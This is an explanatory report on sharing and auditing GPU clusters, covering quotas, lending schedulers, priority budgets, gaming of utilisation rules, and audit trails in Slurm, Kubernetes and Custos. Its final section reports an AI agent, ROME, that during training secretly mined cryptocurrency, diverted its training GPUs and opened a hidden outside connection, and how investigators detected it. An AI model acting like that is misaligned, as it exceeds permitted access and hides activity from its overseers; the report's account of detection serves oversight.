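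### What an approval tool can promise

A web portal such as ColdFront can record that a lab may use 16 GPUs until June, and it can warn staff before they guarantee more GPUs than the cluster has. Without a scheduler, it has no information about which nodes are free, broken or badly connected, so it can't ensure that a job will start today or that a lab will get its lent GPUs back within ten minutes.

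Waits are hard to predict, even for a scheduler. *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* proves that finding the best order for jobs that need several resources is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. The paper also tested a standard waiting-time formula on a small Kueue installation with short artificial jobs, and its estimates were 2.3 to 18 times too long. Averaging recent waits, with more weight on the latest, gave better predictions. The test didn't include network topology, which would probably make prediction harder.

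The same paper distinguishes waiting jobs that will fit once others finish from jobs that request more than their queue could ever have, even if it borrowed everything it was allowed to. An approval portal with access to each queue's quota and borrowing limit could reject the second kind immediately, as Slurm can. It would still miss jobs that are within quota but can't fit on the machines, such as a program that needs 16 GPUs in one node on a cluster whose nodes have eight.

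An approval tool is still worth having because it settles who is entitled to which GPUs. When Runway's software stops a borrower, it enforces a decision people made earlier about who owns those GPUs. The record also helps when something goes wrong, because a lab that knows it has 16 unused GPUs in its quota can ask the operator about fragmentation instead of spending a month applying for a larger award.

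Approvers can guarantee something closer to what a job needs, such as two whole nodes instead of 16 GPUs for a lab that runs two-node jobs. If the operator sets aside two particular nodes, other people's small jobs can't fragment them, but the nodes will be idle whenever the lab has nothing to run. Keeping a spare node for breakdowns makes the guarantee stronger but reserves another eight GPUs.

A temporary reservation is cheaper. The scheduler chooses two nodes, stops putting new jobs on them and waits for the current ones to finish. In the example cluster, each of these nodes starts with two free GPUs. Suppose the jobs on the first node end after 6 hours and those on the second after 12:

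First node: 2 GPUs × 12 hours + 6 GPUs × 6 hours = 60 GPU-hours idle

Second node: 2 GPUs × 12 hours = 24 GPU-hours idle

The lab gets its two nodes after 12 hours, but 84 GPU-hours sit idle in the meantime. Short jobs can use some of that time if they are certain to finish before the lab's job starts.

Preemption avoids most of this waiting but moves the cost to whoever loses the GPUs. It also relies on checkpoints, and ADMIN Magazine warns that saving large ones can overload shared storage. *ReclaimNet* (2026), a study of GPU sharing on university campuses, gives a formula for the share of time a job loses:

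loss = λ × Δt ÷ 2 + C ÷ (B × Δt)

Here λ is the number of sudden evictions per hour, Δt is the number of hours between checkpoints, C is the size of a checkpoint and B is the speed at which the job can save it. The first part is the work lost in evictions, on average half an interval each time. The second is the time spent saving. The loss is smallest when the two parts are equal:

Δt = √(2C ÷ (λ × B))

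Suppose a large training job takes five minutes to save a checkpoint and loses its GPUs every ten hours on average. It should save about every 77 minutes and will lose about 13% of its time, not counting restarts. A small model that loses its GPUs equally often but saves in five seconds should do so about every 10 minutes and would lose less than 2%. Borrowed GPUs therefore suit the student's small language models much better than a large training job.

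A warning can prevent any loss of work, but *ReclaimNet* shows that the job needs enough notice to save a final checkpoint and restart elsewhere. If restarting also takes five minutes, the large job needs ten minutes' notice. *GFS* reports that cloud companies often give only about 30 seconds. The owner of the GPUs has to wait while the borrower saves its work, so anyone who approves a guaranteed minimum should also state how quickly the owner can expect to get it.

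## Do quotas waste GPUs, and how do users respond to them?

A fixed quota leaves GPUs idle whenever its team has nothing to run. Scarcity also leads some researchers to hold hardware they aren't using or ask for more than they need. Idle hardware is easier to measure than this behaviour, but it is hard to tell how much of the idle time results from quotas.

### One week on a university cluster

For *DeepShare*, researchers at Beihang University and the University of Leeds recorded a week of activity on a university cluster with 219 GPUs. Twelve groups shared the cluster under fixed monthly quotas. On average, the GPUs used 19.8% of their computing capacity and 18.5% of their memory, although jobs were queued.

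Demand came in bursts, mostly between ten and noon and between two and six. A group would fill its quota, making its later jobs wait, and then leave the same GPUs idle until its members submitted more work. Short jobs, which typically ran for less than half an hour, waited a median of 47 minutes. They made up 62% of submissions but used 11% of the GPU-hours.

The researchers blame rigid rules for most of the low utilisation. Their data fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the 19.8% combines GPUs that no job held with GPUs that a job held and barely used. If the average covers every GPU in the cluster, very different situations could have produced it:

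| Share of GPUs assigned to jobs | Average utilisation inside those jobs | Cluster average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22% | 19.8% |
| 50% | 40% | 19.8% |
| 25% | 79% | 19.8% |

In the first row, only a tenth of the GPUs are free to lend, and better programs would help far more than better quotas. In the last row, three quarters of the cluster is free and the programs are fairly efficient.

Some of the unused capacity was on GPUs that were already running jobs. In 41% of pairs of jobs running at the same time, one job used the GPU's processors heavily but needed little memory, while the other had different needs, so the two could probably have shared a GPU. The cluster also ran jobs first come, first served, which makes short jobs wait behind long ones with or without quotas. The study had no comparison group, such as a similar cluster without quotas.

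Low utilisation isn't always waste. Aalto Scientific Computing, which runs Aalto University's Triton cluster, gives several examples in *The dilemma of setting Slurm parameters*. Some programs do most of their work on ordinary processors but still finish much sooner with a GPU, and others depend on code that the researcher can't change. The staff want to get the most research done, which may require leaving some GPUs partly idle.

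### What lending changed in tests

The DeepShare scheduler lets groups borrow idle quota. Users label each job "guaranteed" or "best-effort". Guaranteed jobs count against the group's quota, and the scheduler never preempts them. Best-effort jobs run on spare GPUs, up to twice the group's quota by default, and the scheduler can stop them when another group needs its share.

To decide who goes first, the scheduler calculates how much of its entitlement each group is getting:

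assurance = guaranteed GPUs the group has ÷ the smaller of its quota and the guaranteed GPUs it wants

A group with a quota of 16 that wants 40 GPUs and has 12 scores 12 ÷ 16 = 0.75. Claiming to want 80 wouldn't change the score, so the group gains nothing by exaggerating. A group with the same quota that wants only 8 GPUs and has them scores 1, so leaving half its quota unused doesn't lower its score.

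The scheduler first serves the groups with the lowest scores, which it averages over a fraction of a second to smooth out brief changes. Among groups with similar scores, it starts the job with the shortest predicted running time. It bases these predictions on past jobs, with an average error of 32%. It can also put two jobs on one GPU if at least one is best-effort and neither is expected to slow down too much. It is stricter about sharing GPUs when either job's group has less than its entitlement.

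The researchers replayed 23,859 jobs from Venus, a public set of records from 2020, under several schedulers with the same quotas:

| Scheduler | GPU utilisation | Average wait | Average time from submission to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 39.6% | 14.6 hours | 17.9 hours |
| Shortest job first | 40.0% | 2.6 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Lucid, which also puts two jobs on a GPU | 54.5% | 33 minutes | 3.9 hours |
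| DeepShare | 70.6% | 18 minutes | 3.6 hours |

Two other schedulers, which changed only the order of jobs, cut the average wait to about 50 minutes but left utilisation at 39%.

Starting the shortest jobs first reduced the average wait by 82% without changing the quotas, so most of the waiting in this replay came from the order of the queue. Much of the gain in utilisation came from putting two jobs on one GPU. Allowing this less often reduced DeepShare's utilisation to 55.3% and removed about half of its improvement over first come, first served. Clusters with and without quotas run programs that can't fill a GPU, so sharing can help both.

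The Venus records contain no quotas, so the researchers invented them. They also replayed 3,200 jobs from their own university's cluster, where the quotas were real. In that simulation, jobs waited an average of 27 hours under first come, first served with fixed quotas. The cluster's actual average was 74 minutes, although the researchers describe its rules in the same way, so the simulated baseline must be much harsher than the real system. DeepShare's 19 minutes is still a large improvement on 74 minutes, but a much smaller one than on 27 hours.

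The most direct evidence about quotas comes from a small test on physical hardware, in which researchers ran 50 jobs on 16 GPUs. With fixed quotas, jobs waited an average of 705 seconds and the whole batch took 4,430 seconds. Lending GPUs across quotas cut the average wait by 37% and the total time by 24%. Putting two jobs on a GPU without lending only reduced the average wait to 691 seconds, but combining the two methods reduced it to 233 seconds.

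The 24% is the closest thing here to a measurement of the loss caused by rigid quotas, although DeepShare may also have run the jobs in a better order. It comes from one batch of jobs, 77% of which needed only one GPU, so lending might help less where most jobs need whole nodes. Lending also appears to have helped at Runway, where Kafonek and Dorsey credit a system built around it with raising utilisation by more than 20 percentage points.

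The researchers also tried DeepShare without the assurance score. Utilisation stayed about the same or rose slightly, but groups got what they were due only 66% of the time, compared with about 92% with it. A manager who compared only utilisation might therefore have chosen the version without the score.

A replay assumes that people would submit the same jobs under any rules. On a real cluster, DeepShare's users would soon learn that guaranteed jobs are not preempted and that jobs with short expected running times start sooner. They could label trivial work as guaranteed, or split a long job into many short ones.

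### How every job at Ai2 became high priority

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that develops open AI models, describes in *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* what happened when its researchers adapted to the rules. It reports that about 150 researchers share several clusters with thousands of GPUs in total, and that at any moment they want two to three times as many GPUs as are available.

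Under the old system, researchers gave each job a priority and could exempt it from preemption. Each team had a cap on how many GPUs its exempt jobs could use, but its other jobs could exceed the cap when GPUs were idle.

Some researchers at Ai2 began submitting placeholder jobs, which did nothing except hold GPUs until the researchers wanted to connect to them. When a training run failed, they understandably wanted to find the fault immediately, and a new debugging job couldn't start quickly enough.

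Priorities failed for a similar reason. Researchers could mark a job "high" without penalty, and each one who did pushed the remaining jobs further back, which gave their owners a reason to do the same. Eventually 100% of the jobs that ran were marked high, so the label no longer helped the scheduler choose between them. Jobs honestly marked as less urgent got no GPU time.

Exemptions from preemption also made work for the engineers, who had to negotiate with the owners of exempt jobs before shutting down a node for repairs. These negotiations took up most of the time on-call engineers spent answering support requests.

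Ai2 first tried controlling priorities more tightly. This didn't address the cause, because GPUs were still scarce and researchers still gained by exaggerating their jobs' importance. Staff who check each claim also usually know less about a job's value than its owner does.

Ai2 then gave important projects sole use of certain GPUs. The project teams had a reason to use these GPUs well, but research doesn't produce a steady flow of jobs, so the GPUs sat idle whenever their teams had nothing ready to run.

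### Budgets instead of priorities

Ai2 has replaced its priorities with budgets of GPU time. Its leaders decide in advance what share each research effort should get, and managers divide that share among their projects and researchers. The scheduler uses these shares to rank jobs as they arrive. Ai2 reasons that leaders can decide which projects matter most, but nobody can forecast exactly when a project will need GPUs, because that depends on experiments nobody has done yet.

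Here is an invented example for a cluster of 1,000 GPUs. The leaders give language models 50% of the time, their manager gives one project 40% of that, and the project's leader gives one researcher a quarter of the project's share:

50% × 40% × 25% = 5%

Under fair share, the researcher can expect an average of 50 GPUs, or 8,400 GPU-hours a week. No particular GPUs have to be kept idle for her, because the share is only an average.

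In a system like this, calling a job urgent doesn't increase the budget. Each experiment she runs leaves less GPU time for the next, so she has a reason to choose the better one. Placeholders also use up her budget, but that may be a weak deterrent. Holding eight GPUs for 12 hours would take 96 GPU-hours, just over 1% of her weekly budget, and she might happily accept that to avoid a long wait.

Ai2's scheduler also includes what Ai2 calls a time-slicing contract. Time slicing generally means that jobs take turns on the same GPUs instead of keeping them until they finish. Limited turns would make it harder to hold GPUs indefinitely and would give engineers regular chances to repair machines.

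Ai2 says its new system has replaced case-by-case arguments about GPU time with a transparent budgeting process. That should save its engineers a lot of trouble, but managers still have to argue about the budgets. A project whose manager argues badly could be short of GPUs for months, much as OpenAI's Superalignment team was. Ai2 introduced budgets, fair share and time slicing together, so we can't tell from its experience which helped most.

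### Small jobs in Hong Kong

The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology handles debugging differently. *Design and Operation of Shared Machine Learning Clusters on Campus*, by Xu, Sun and colleagues, describes a system the university has used since early 2021. The system manages more than 160 GPUs for over 480 users, who have submitted more than 28,000 jobs, or about 58 each.

The university divides some eight-GPU machines into parts with one, two or four GPUs and reserves them for small requests. It also allows remote debugging only in jobs with one or two GPUs. These rules encourage users to test programs on a small scale first and prevent them from holding 64 GPUs while they look for a simple mistake. But they also make it harder to debug faults that appear only when a program runs on many GPUs.

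Everyone else waits in a roughly first-come, first-served queue, which Xu and colleagues compare to the way universities manage other public facilities. When the first job doesn't fit, smaller jobs may go ahead until their combined size equals that of the first job. If the first job needs 32 GPUs, later jobs that need 32 in total can pass it, and then it goes next. Without this limit, researchers could delay a large job for a long time by splitting their own work into small pieces.

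Users can request only one, two, four or eight GPUs on each node, which leaves fewer spare GPUs that are hard to allocate. But a researcher who needs five has to request eight and leave three idle.

The operators received only one request for help per 940 jobs over 12 months, so the system seems easy to use. The figure doesn't show whether the rules reduced hoarding, and it would miss any users who gave up without contacting anyone. Xu and colleagues designed the system and operate it, so theirs is an insider's account, like Ai2's.

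Aalto University's staff also try to keep some GPUs available for debugging, with a time limit of around 15 minutes. Aalto Scientific Computing says these GPUs are mostly idle, but this lets debugging jobs start quickly.

### Why people pad their requests

Applicants for computing time may also inflate their requests, much as users inflate priorities. Suppose ten groups each need 100,000 GPU-hours, the programme has 500,000 to award, and it cuts every request by the same percentage.

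| What the groups request | An honest group gets | An exaggerating group gets |
|---|---|---|
| All ten request 100,000 | 50,000 | – |
| Nine request 200,000, one requests 100,000 | 26,316 | 52,632 |
| All ten request 200,000 | – | 50,000 |

If every group exaggerates its request, nobody gains, but one honest group alongside nine that exaggerate loses almost half its computing time. Even honest people may therefore feel they have to pad their requests. Reviewers can reduce the problem by asking for test runs, as the Kempner Institute does.

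People may also cheat on a measurement if they know a reward depends on it. In their 2011 paper on Dominant Resource Fairness, Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave users dedicated machines only if they could guarantee high utilisation. The users soon began to "sprinkle their code with infinite loops", which kept the processors busy without doing useful work. Ai2 retells the story as a warning. This is an anecdote about one unnamed company, and the machines may not have been GPU servers, but the same trick would work on a GPU.

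### Comparing the remedies

Operators have several ways to discourage waste, and each creates a new incentive. The evidence for most of them is thin.

| Remedy | What it discourages | What it may invite | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Saving hours indefinitely | A rush of low-value jobs before the end date | Warning from the operator of Isambard-AI |
| Clawback | Sitting on an award that others could use | Filler jobs that make a project look active | Reasoning about incentives |
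| Charging | Holding GPUs for longer than necessary | Hoarding wherever the price is lowest | Published rules, without measured effects |
| Budgets | Marking every job as urgent | Lobbying the people who set the budgets | Ai2's report on its own system |
| Idle-job termination | Leaving a GPU unused | Artificial load | One anecdote, from 2011 |

Putting an end date on each allocation lets an operator plan, because unused allocations don't accumulate from year to year. ACCESS, for example, takes back whatever a project hasn't used when its award ends. The difficulty is that many projects may have the same end date.

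Suppose a cluster can deliver 100,000 GPU-hours a month and its operators have awarded projects 1.1 million for the calendar year. If the projects use only 70,000 a month through September, they have 470,000 left, but the cluster can deliver only 300,000 in the last three months. The projects therefore lose at least 170,000 GPU-hours of their awards, even though 270,000 sat idle earlier in the year.

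Different end dates for different projects would spread out the rush. Fair share avoids a fixed deadline because the scheduler gives past use less weight over time. At Aalto, usage counts half as much after 14 days. But a group can't save up priority for long, so fair share suits steady work better than one big run at the end of a project.

An operator can also take back part of an award before it expires (**clawback**). If a project with 12,000 GPU-hours for the year has used only 1,000 by July, the operator might give 3,000 of the remaining hours to someone else. This makes idle hours available while there is still time to use them.

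A project may be slow to use its hours because its data haven't arrived. If its leader knows that the operator will check usage in July, she can run pointless jobs in June to avoid losing hours. The operator would do better to ask for a short plan before taking back any hours, and to let the project keep them if the cluster has room for everyone.

**Charging.** Charging users makes them think about the resources they hold, but the effect depends on what the operator counts. At the University of Copenhagen's computer science department (DIKU), as on Isambard-AI, the bill depends on the resources a job requests and how long it actually runs, according to DIKU's *Slurm scheduling*. Requesting more time than a job needs therefore doesn't increase the bill.

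A different Slurm limit does discourage long requests. It multiplies each running job's GPUs by its length and caps the total. In an example from Aalto's staff, a cap of 120 GPU-hours would let a user run one GPU for five days or thirty GPUs for four hours. People can therefore fill an empty cluster with short jobs but not with long ones. NSC's *Scheduling policy and limits* sets a similar rule for a Swedish cluster, where the jobs a project has scheduled at one time can't exceed its monthly allocation. Researchers can respond by splitting a long run into shorter jobs. This is mostly good if their programs save checkpoints, but each job may wait in the queue.

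The University of Chicago charges more for better service. UChicago Data Science Institute's *Job Scheduling & Priority Policy* describes three tiers, which count differently towards a user's fair share:

| Tier | Cost per GPU-hour | Protection from preemption | Limits per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1 | None, after the first five minutes | 24 jobs at once, normally 12 hours each |
| Protected | 4 | Full | One job, 2 hours |
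| Interactive | 8 | Full, and can preempt general jobs | One job, 4 hours |

At Ai2, users could choose "high" priority without penalty, and everyone did. In Chicago, a four-hour interactive session with eight GPUs counts as 256 GPU-hours instead of 32, so researchers have a reason to use the general tier for ordinary training. The job limits also prevent them from giving priority to all their jobs.

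The charging rates leave a loophole. A 12-hour placeholder on one general-tier GPU is charged 12 units, the same as a 90-minute interactive session. Someone who wants a GPU available all day may therefore prefer the placeholder and accept the risk of preemption. Charges also shrink quickly because Chicago halves recorded usage every two days, so after a week the heavily charged session counts as only about 23 GPU-hours. A student about to graduate may not care about her future priority.

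The University of Pittsburgh doesn't charge for preemptible jobs. According to Pitt CRC's *Preemptible Partitions*, these jobs are also exempt from the usual caps on each group. This helps fill idle hardware, but users have no financial reason to avoid running a useless experiment, which may delay a better one if both are in the free tier.

**Idle-job termination.** The most direct response to hoarding is to stop jobs that aren't using their GPUs. This would have worked against Ai2's placeholders, at least at first. Suppose the rule stops any job whose GPU has been idle for an hour. A researcher can defeat it with a few lines of code that run a large calculation for one minute in every fifty. If the operator then requires an average utilisation of 50%, her fake calculation has to run half the time, which wastes more electricity and still doesn't free the GPU.

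Such a rule can also stop honest work, such as a program that spends an hour preparing data before it trains. Aalto's staff take a gentler approach. They look for people with low GPU efficiency and invite them to a help session, because they think anyone who uses expensive hardware has a duty to try to use it well. Sometimes they find that the program is already as efficient as it can be. This approach takes staff time, but it gives researchers no reason to run fake calculations, because the staff are trying to make their programs faster.

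Time limits are harder to get around than utilisation checks. Chicago's interactive sessions end after four hours however busy the GPU looks, so users can't extend them by running an infinite loop.

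## What can audit records prove, and what do they miss?

A shared cluster leaves records at every stage, from the approval of a request to the load on each GPU. Different programs keep these records, often under the control of different people. To check whether a project received its allocation and used it properly, an auditor has to join the records into an audit trail, a time-ordered account of who requested, approved, changed and used the allocation.

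### Decisions, rule changes and usage

| Kind of record | Example | Where it usually is | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | A reviewer approves 5,000 GPU-hours and gives a reason | Web portal | Who agreed to the award, and why |
| Rule change | An administrator raises a project's cap from 32 GPUs to 64 | Slurm's database or the Kubernetes audit log | Who changed the limit that the software enforces |
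| Usage | A job holds 16 GPUs for 20 hours | Slurm's database and the monitoring system | Which account held which GPUs, and how busy they were |

An auditor needs records of approvals, limits and usage. Usage records don't show whether anyone approved the work, and an approval doesn't show whether an administrator ever entered the right limit. Usage records come from the scheduler, which logs the hardware each job held, and from sensors in the GPUs, which measure how busy the GPUs were.

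### Change requests and diffs in Custos

Custos is open-source software from the Apache Software Foundation for managing allocations across several clusters. Apache's *Compute Allocation Management* describes its design, which separates a request from the resulting change. A user who wants more computing time submits a change request, which begins as "pending". An administrator at the centre that runs the cluster approves or rejects it, and Custos logs these events. After an approval, Custos creates a "diff" that records what changed in the allocation, when and why.

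Because Custos keeps rejected requests too, an auditor can check whether a centre refuses some groups more often than others. The diffs also let her work out what a project's limit should have been on any date. Suppose a project starts with 5,000 GPU-hours, gains 2,000 in April and loses 500 in May:

5,000 + 2,000 − 500 = 6,500

If the scheduler's limit in June is 8,000, somebody has changed it without going through Custos.

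Custos charges in service units, and each exchange rate applies for a stated period. In Apache's example, one unit covers 10 hours on an H200 GPU, so Custos charges 32 units for a job that uses 320 GPU-hours. If the centre later changed the rate to 8 hours per unit, the same job would use 40 units. Custos stores both the GPU-hours and the original charge, so a new rate doesn't change past charges.

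Software can make some changes without a request. ACCESS's software, for example, can create a diff directly to top up or deactivate a project. This saves staff from approving routine changes, but the decision behind the diff is in ACCESS's records, and an auditor has to find it through the project's original ACCESS number. Apache's description of a diff includes what changed, when and why, but not who made the change. An auditor can look up the request for an ordinary change, but an automated change has none, so its stated reason should name the program that made it.

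### What Slurm records, and who can edit it

Slurm stores each rule change as a transaction. According to SchedMD's *sacctmgr*, an administrator can list each transaction's time, type of action and details, along with who made it and which accounts or users it applied to. She can also search by person or account, for example to find every change one colleague has made to one project since March. The list has no field for a reason, so it can show that someone doubled a cap but not whether a committee had approved the change.

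The command that manages accounts can also edit parts of a job's record, including its comments and the list of resources it used. A coordinator can move a job between the accounts she manages. This is useful when a student accidentally charges the wrong project, but it could also hide overspending.

An operator can make a record false while repairing it in good faith. Occasionally a job ends but the database doesn't record that it ended. SchedMD calls this a runaway job. When an operator fixes the record, Slurm sets the end time to the latest of the job's submission, eligibility and start times, which for a normal job is the start time. A job that held 16 GPUs for 20 hours is therefore recorded as having run for no time, and its 320 GPU-hours disappear when Slurm recalculates the project's usage. Measurements from the GPUs would still show that they had been busy.

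### Kubernetes audit levels

In Kubernetes, people and programs make changes by sending requests to a central program called the API server, which can log them. Kubernetes' *Auditing* defines four levels of detail. Suppose an administrator called jlee raises a team's quota from 32 GPUs to 64:

| Level | What Kubernetes logs | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Metadata | The user, time, object and action | jlee changed the team's quota at 14:02 |
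| Request | The same, plus the content of the request | The new value is 64 |
| RequestResponse | The same, plus the reply | The new value, and the quota as Kubernetes returned it |

The "Metadata" level would record too little here, since an increase from 32 to 64 would look the same as a cut to 16. The higher levels record the new value, but an auditor may need the entry for the previous change to learn the old one.

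Kubernetes records no audit events until an administrator supplies a policy file that sets audit levels. It then applies the first rule that matches each request and ignores requests that match no rule, according to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*. A broad "None" rule near the top of the file can therefore override a later, more specific rule about quotas.

Busy clusters can lose entries too. When Kubernetes sends its log to another server, it normally holds entries in a buffer that fits 10,000 and drops any that don't fit. A stricter mode refuses a request if Kubernetes can't log its arrival. This makes the record more complete, but a fault in the logging system could stop everyone from starting work.

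The audit log can show that a student created a program with eight GPUs, but neither the log nor a Kubernetes quota adds up GPU-hours.

### One job from approval to GPU

Here is an invented trail for one of the student's jobs, in which each record contains something that leads to the next.

| Record | Content | Link to the next record |
|---|---|---|
| Request R-118 | The supervisor asks for 5,000 GPU-hours, and a reviewer approves on 2 March with a reason | Request number |
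| Allocation A-307 | The award from R-118, valid until 2 June | Cluster and Slurm account name, "smallmodels" |
| Slurm transaction | On 3 March at 10:12, jlee limits smallmodels to 300,000 GPU-minutes | Cluster and account name |
| Slurm association | The student's login, mlopez, may use smallmodels on this cluster | Cluster, account and login |
| Job 55120 | mlopez holds 16 GPUs on nodes n101 to n104 from 14:00 on 9 March to 10:00 on 10 March | Node names, GPU numbers and times |
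| GPU measurements | The 16 GPUs average 83% utilisation during those hours | Job number |
| Charge | The centre deducts 320 GPU-hours from A-307 | Back to the allocation |

An auditor can also work backwards from the hardware. If she notices a busy GPU on n102 at three in the morning, she can find job 55120, then the account, the limit and the reviewer's reason.

The trail fails if any of these identifiers is ambiguous. A centre might delete the smallmodels account and reuse its name for another project two years later. Slurm can eventually reuse job numbers, so the auditor also needs the cluster and the submission time. If staff replace a broken GPU, "the third GPU on n102" refers to a different chip, and only the serial number distinguishes the two.

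Clocks also have to agree. If the clock on n102 runs ten minutes fast, it stamps a measurement from 13:50 as 14:00, so the last ten minutes of the previous job look like the first ten minutes of the student's.

### Where the trail breaks

The trail above proves that somebody used the login mlopez, but that could have been the student, a friend with her password or her AI agent. Similarly, when several programs share a service account, its login doesn't show which program used it.

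**Changes outside the portal.** If jlee raises the student's cap directly in Slurm, Slurm records a transaction that has no matching request in the portal. A centre can find such changes by comparing Slurm's transactions with the portal's approvals every night. Some will be legitimate emergency repairs, so jlee should have to add a reason the next day. The comparison is easy if the script that changes limits also logs the request number. Otherwise, staff have to match entries by date, which is tedious.

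**Work outside the scheduler.** A person who can log in directly to a node may be able to run a program on its GPUs without submitting a job. Slurm then has no record of the usage and charges nobody for it. The best evidence is a GPU that is busy while no job is assigned to it. A centre can detect this by comparing GPU measurements with job records, although an administrator's maintenance test would also be flagged.

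**Retention.** Slurm keeps job and transaction records forever by default, but large databases become slow, so centres often delete old entries. Deleting and archiving records are separate settings in SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, and archiving is off by default. The default archive folder is /tmp, which many Linux machines clear when they restart.

If a centre deletes transactions after six months without archiving them, the record of who set the limit on a one-year allocation disappears halfway through the year. Edmon (2022), in *SlurmDB Archive settings?*, shared safer settings from Harvard, where Slurm archived records before removing them from the live database after six months.

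### Hash chains and separate copies

A hash function turns any text into a short code. Changing a single character of the text produces a different code, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same one. In a hash chain, each record's code also depends on the code before it:

code 1 = hash(record 1)

code 2 = hash(code 1 + record 2)

code 3 = hash(code 2 + record 3)

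Suppose record 2 caps the student at 32 GPUs and someone later changes the cap to 64. When an auditor recalculates code 2, the result no longer matches the stored code. If the forger also replaces code 2, code 3 stops matching, and so on to the end of the log.

An administrator who controls the whole file can change a record and recalculate every later code, which leaves the chain consistent. She could also delete the last ten records, and the remaining chain would still be valid. The remedy is to send the latest code every night to somebody she doesn't control, such as the university's internal auditors. She then can't change yesterday's records undetected, although she can still change today's until that night's code is sent.

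A code shows that someone has altered a record but can't restore the original, so a centre also needs a full copy. Open Security Architecture lists the options for protecting audit records in NIST's security controls, including write-once storage, a physically separate system and cryptographic protection. With a separate system, someone who breaks into the cluster doesn't automatically gain control of its audit records, according to STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components*. Staff should also hear about tampering quickly, and Tarleton State University's *AU-9* requires systems to send an alert when they detect unauthorised changes to logs.

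Slurm's accounting service has an "AuditRPCs" option that logs the sender's address, the user and the type of each request it receives. If a centre copies this log to another machine, deleting a transaction from the database leaves a visible mismatch with the copied log. But someone with the database password can edit the tables without sending a request to the accounting service, so the centre needs to log access to the database too.

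None of this detects a record that was false from the start. If jlee approves a friend's project and falsely gives the reason as "urgent medical research", the hash chain can show only whether the entry was changed afterwards. The same is true of the runaway job whose running time became zero. To find these errors, an auditor needs independent evidence, such as the reviewers' notes or the GPU measurements.

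### What US guidance now asks for

The final version of NIST's general guide to logs dates from 2006, according to NIST's *Log Management*. NIST released a draft revision in 2023 and is still working through comments on it.

NIST's advice on supercomputers is much newer. The draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) adapted 60 of NIST's security controls for these machines. The final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) appeared in May 2026 and adapts the same number.

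The draft says that thousands of processors can log the same event at once, which can slow researchers' work. It therefore recommends removing duplicates and setting priorities. The machines used to manage the cluster should have the most detailed logs, followed by the login machines, with storage and compute nodes last. It also warns against cutting back on records of how administrators use their special privileges.

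This order makes sense against intruders, since someone who takes over the management machines can control everything else. It helps less against an authorised user who runs the wrong program, because the program runs on the compute nodes. A centre can partly make up for this with the scheduler's job records and a few measurements from each GPU, which take far less space than detailed system logs.

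The draft also covers work done outside the scheduler. Users should be able to reach only the compute nodes the scheduler has assigned to them. Administrators should use a separate ordinary account for their own research, which also makes their jobs easier to tell apart from maintenance.

For details, the draft referred readers to a 2021 White House memorandum on logging, which the White House has since replaced. Vought (2026), in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, writes that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Under the new rules, agencies must be able to search their logs immediately for six months and retrieve them for a year. The logs must help identify who performed an operation and which actions changed someone's privileges, and agencies must keep their clocks synchronized.

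The memorandum isn't entirely consistent about retention. Agencies must reach the "Advanced" level within 320 days of a more detailed guide's publication, but that level requires only three months of searchable logs. Only the top level, "Optimal", requires the full six months. "Advanced" also requires agencies to hash their logs regularly.

These rules cover federal agencies and systems that others run for them, so they don't automatically apply to a university's own cluster. A year is also too short for many allocation disputes. If a project runs for twelve months and someone questions its final report six months later, the first approvals are eighteen months old. Records of decisions and rule changes take up very little space, so a centre could easily keep them for several years after a project ends and delete bulky system logs much sooner.

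### Researchers' privacy

Usage records also reveal personal information, such as when a student works, which colleagues she works with and how many of her experiments fail. Even a job's name can be sensitive. One called "retract_check_smith2024" could start a rumour about a retraction before anyone has finished the analysis.

By default, Slurm lets every user see everyone's records. The "PrivateData" setting can restrict users to their own jobs, while account coordinators can still see their group's jobs. Most university clusters should probably turn this on. Users would lose some useful information, such as which group is filling the queue, but the centre can publish totals for each group.

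Logging more detail can also create a security risk. Kubernetes keeps passwords and access keys in objects called secrets. If the log included the full content of requests for secrets, anyone who could read it could steal the passwords and keys. The sample policy in the Kubernetes documentation therefore logs secrets only at the Metadata level, but records changes to running programs in full.

Slurm can store the script that a user submits with each job. These scripts may contain passwords or the names of patients' files. Until recently, a centre could not delete them from the database without also deleting the job records. Nielsen reports in *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05* that the latest version of Slurm can delete the scripts and keep the job records. A centre could now keep scripts for three months to investigate misuse, and keep the much less sensitive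 record of GPU-hours for years.

People should know what is recorded before they log in. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* requires US government systems to display a notice telling users that staff may monitor, record and audit their activity. Even with a notice, staff should view only the records they need. A supervisor who wants to know why a project ran out of hours needs the total for each member, not a list of the nights each student worked.

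### How misuse came to light

In 2014, NSF's inspector general reported that a researcher had used NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoin. He had used more than $150,000 worth of computing to produce bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000. The researcher said he was testing the machines, but neither university had authorised such tests. A test and a mining operation can occupy the same processors for the same hours, so investigators couldn't have settled the question from usage records alone, and the lack of an approval mattered more.

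In March 2026, it became public that an AI agent called ROME had tried to mine cryptocurrency while a research team affiliated with Alibaba was training it. Nobody had told it to, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). The agent also opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) adds that it diverted GPUs from its own training.

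In Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining*, the first sign of the problem was a series of alerts from the cloud provider's firewall about unusual traffic, some of it typical of mining. The researchers first suspected an ordinary break-in, but the alerts continued over several training runs without an obvious pattern. Parameter reports that the team then compared the alert times with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with periods when the AI, ROME, was running tools and code by itself.

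The scheduler's records might well have looked normal throughout, because the team had started the training run itself, the run was supposed to hold those GPUs, and mining keeps a GPU busy. A rule that stops idle jobs wouldn't have helped. The investigators needed a second log, kept by a different system, and clocks that agreed closely enough for them to match entries in the two logs.

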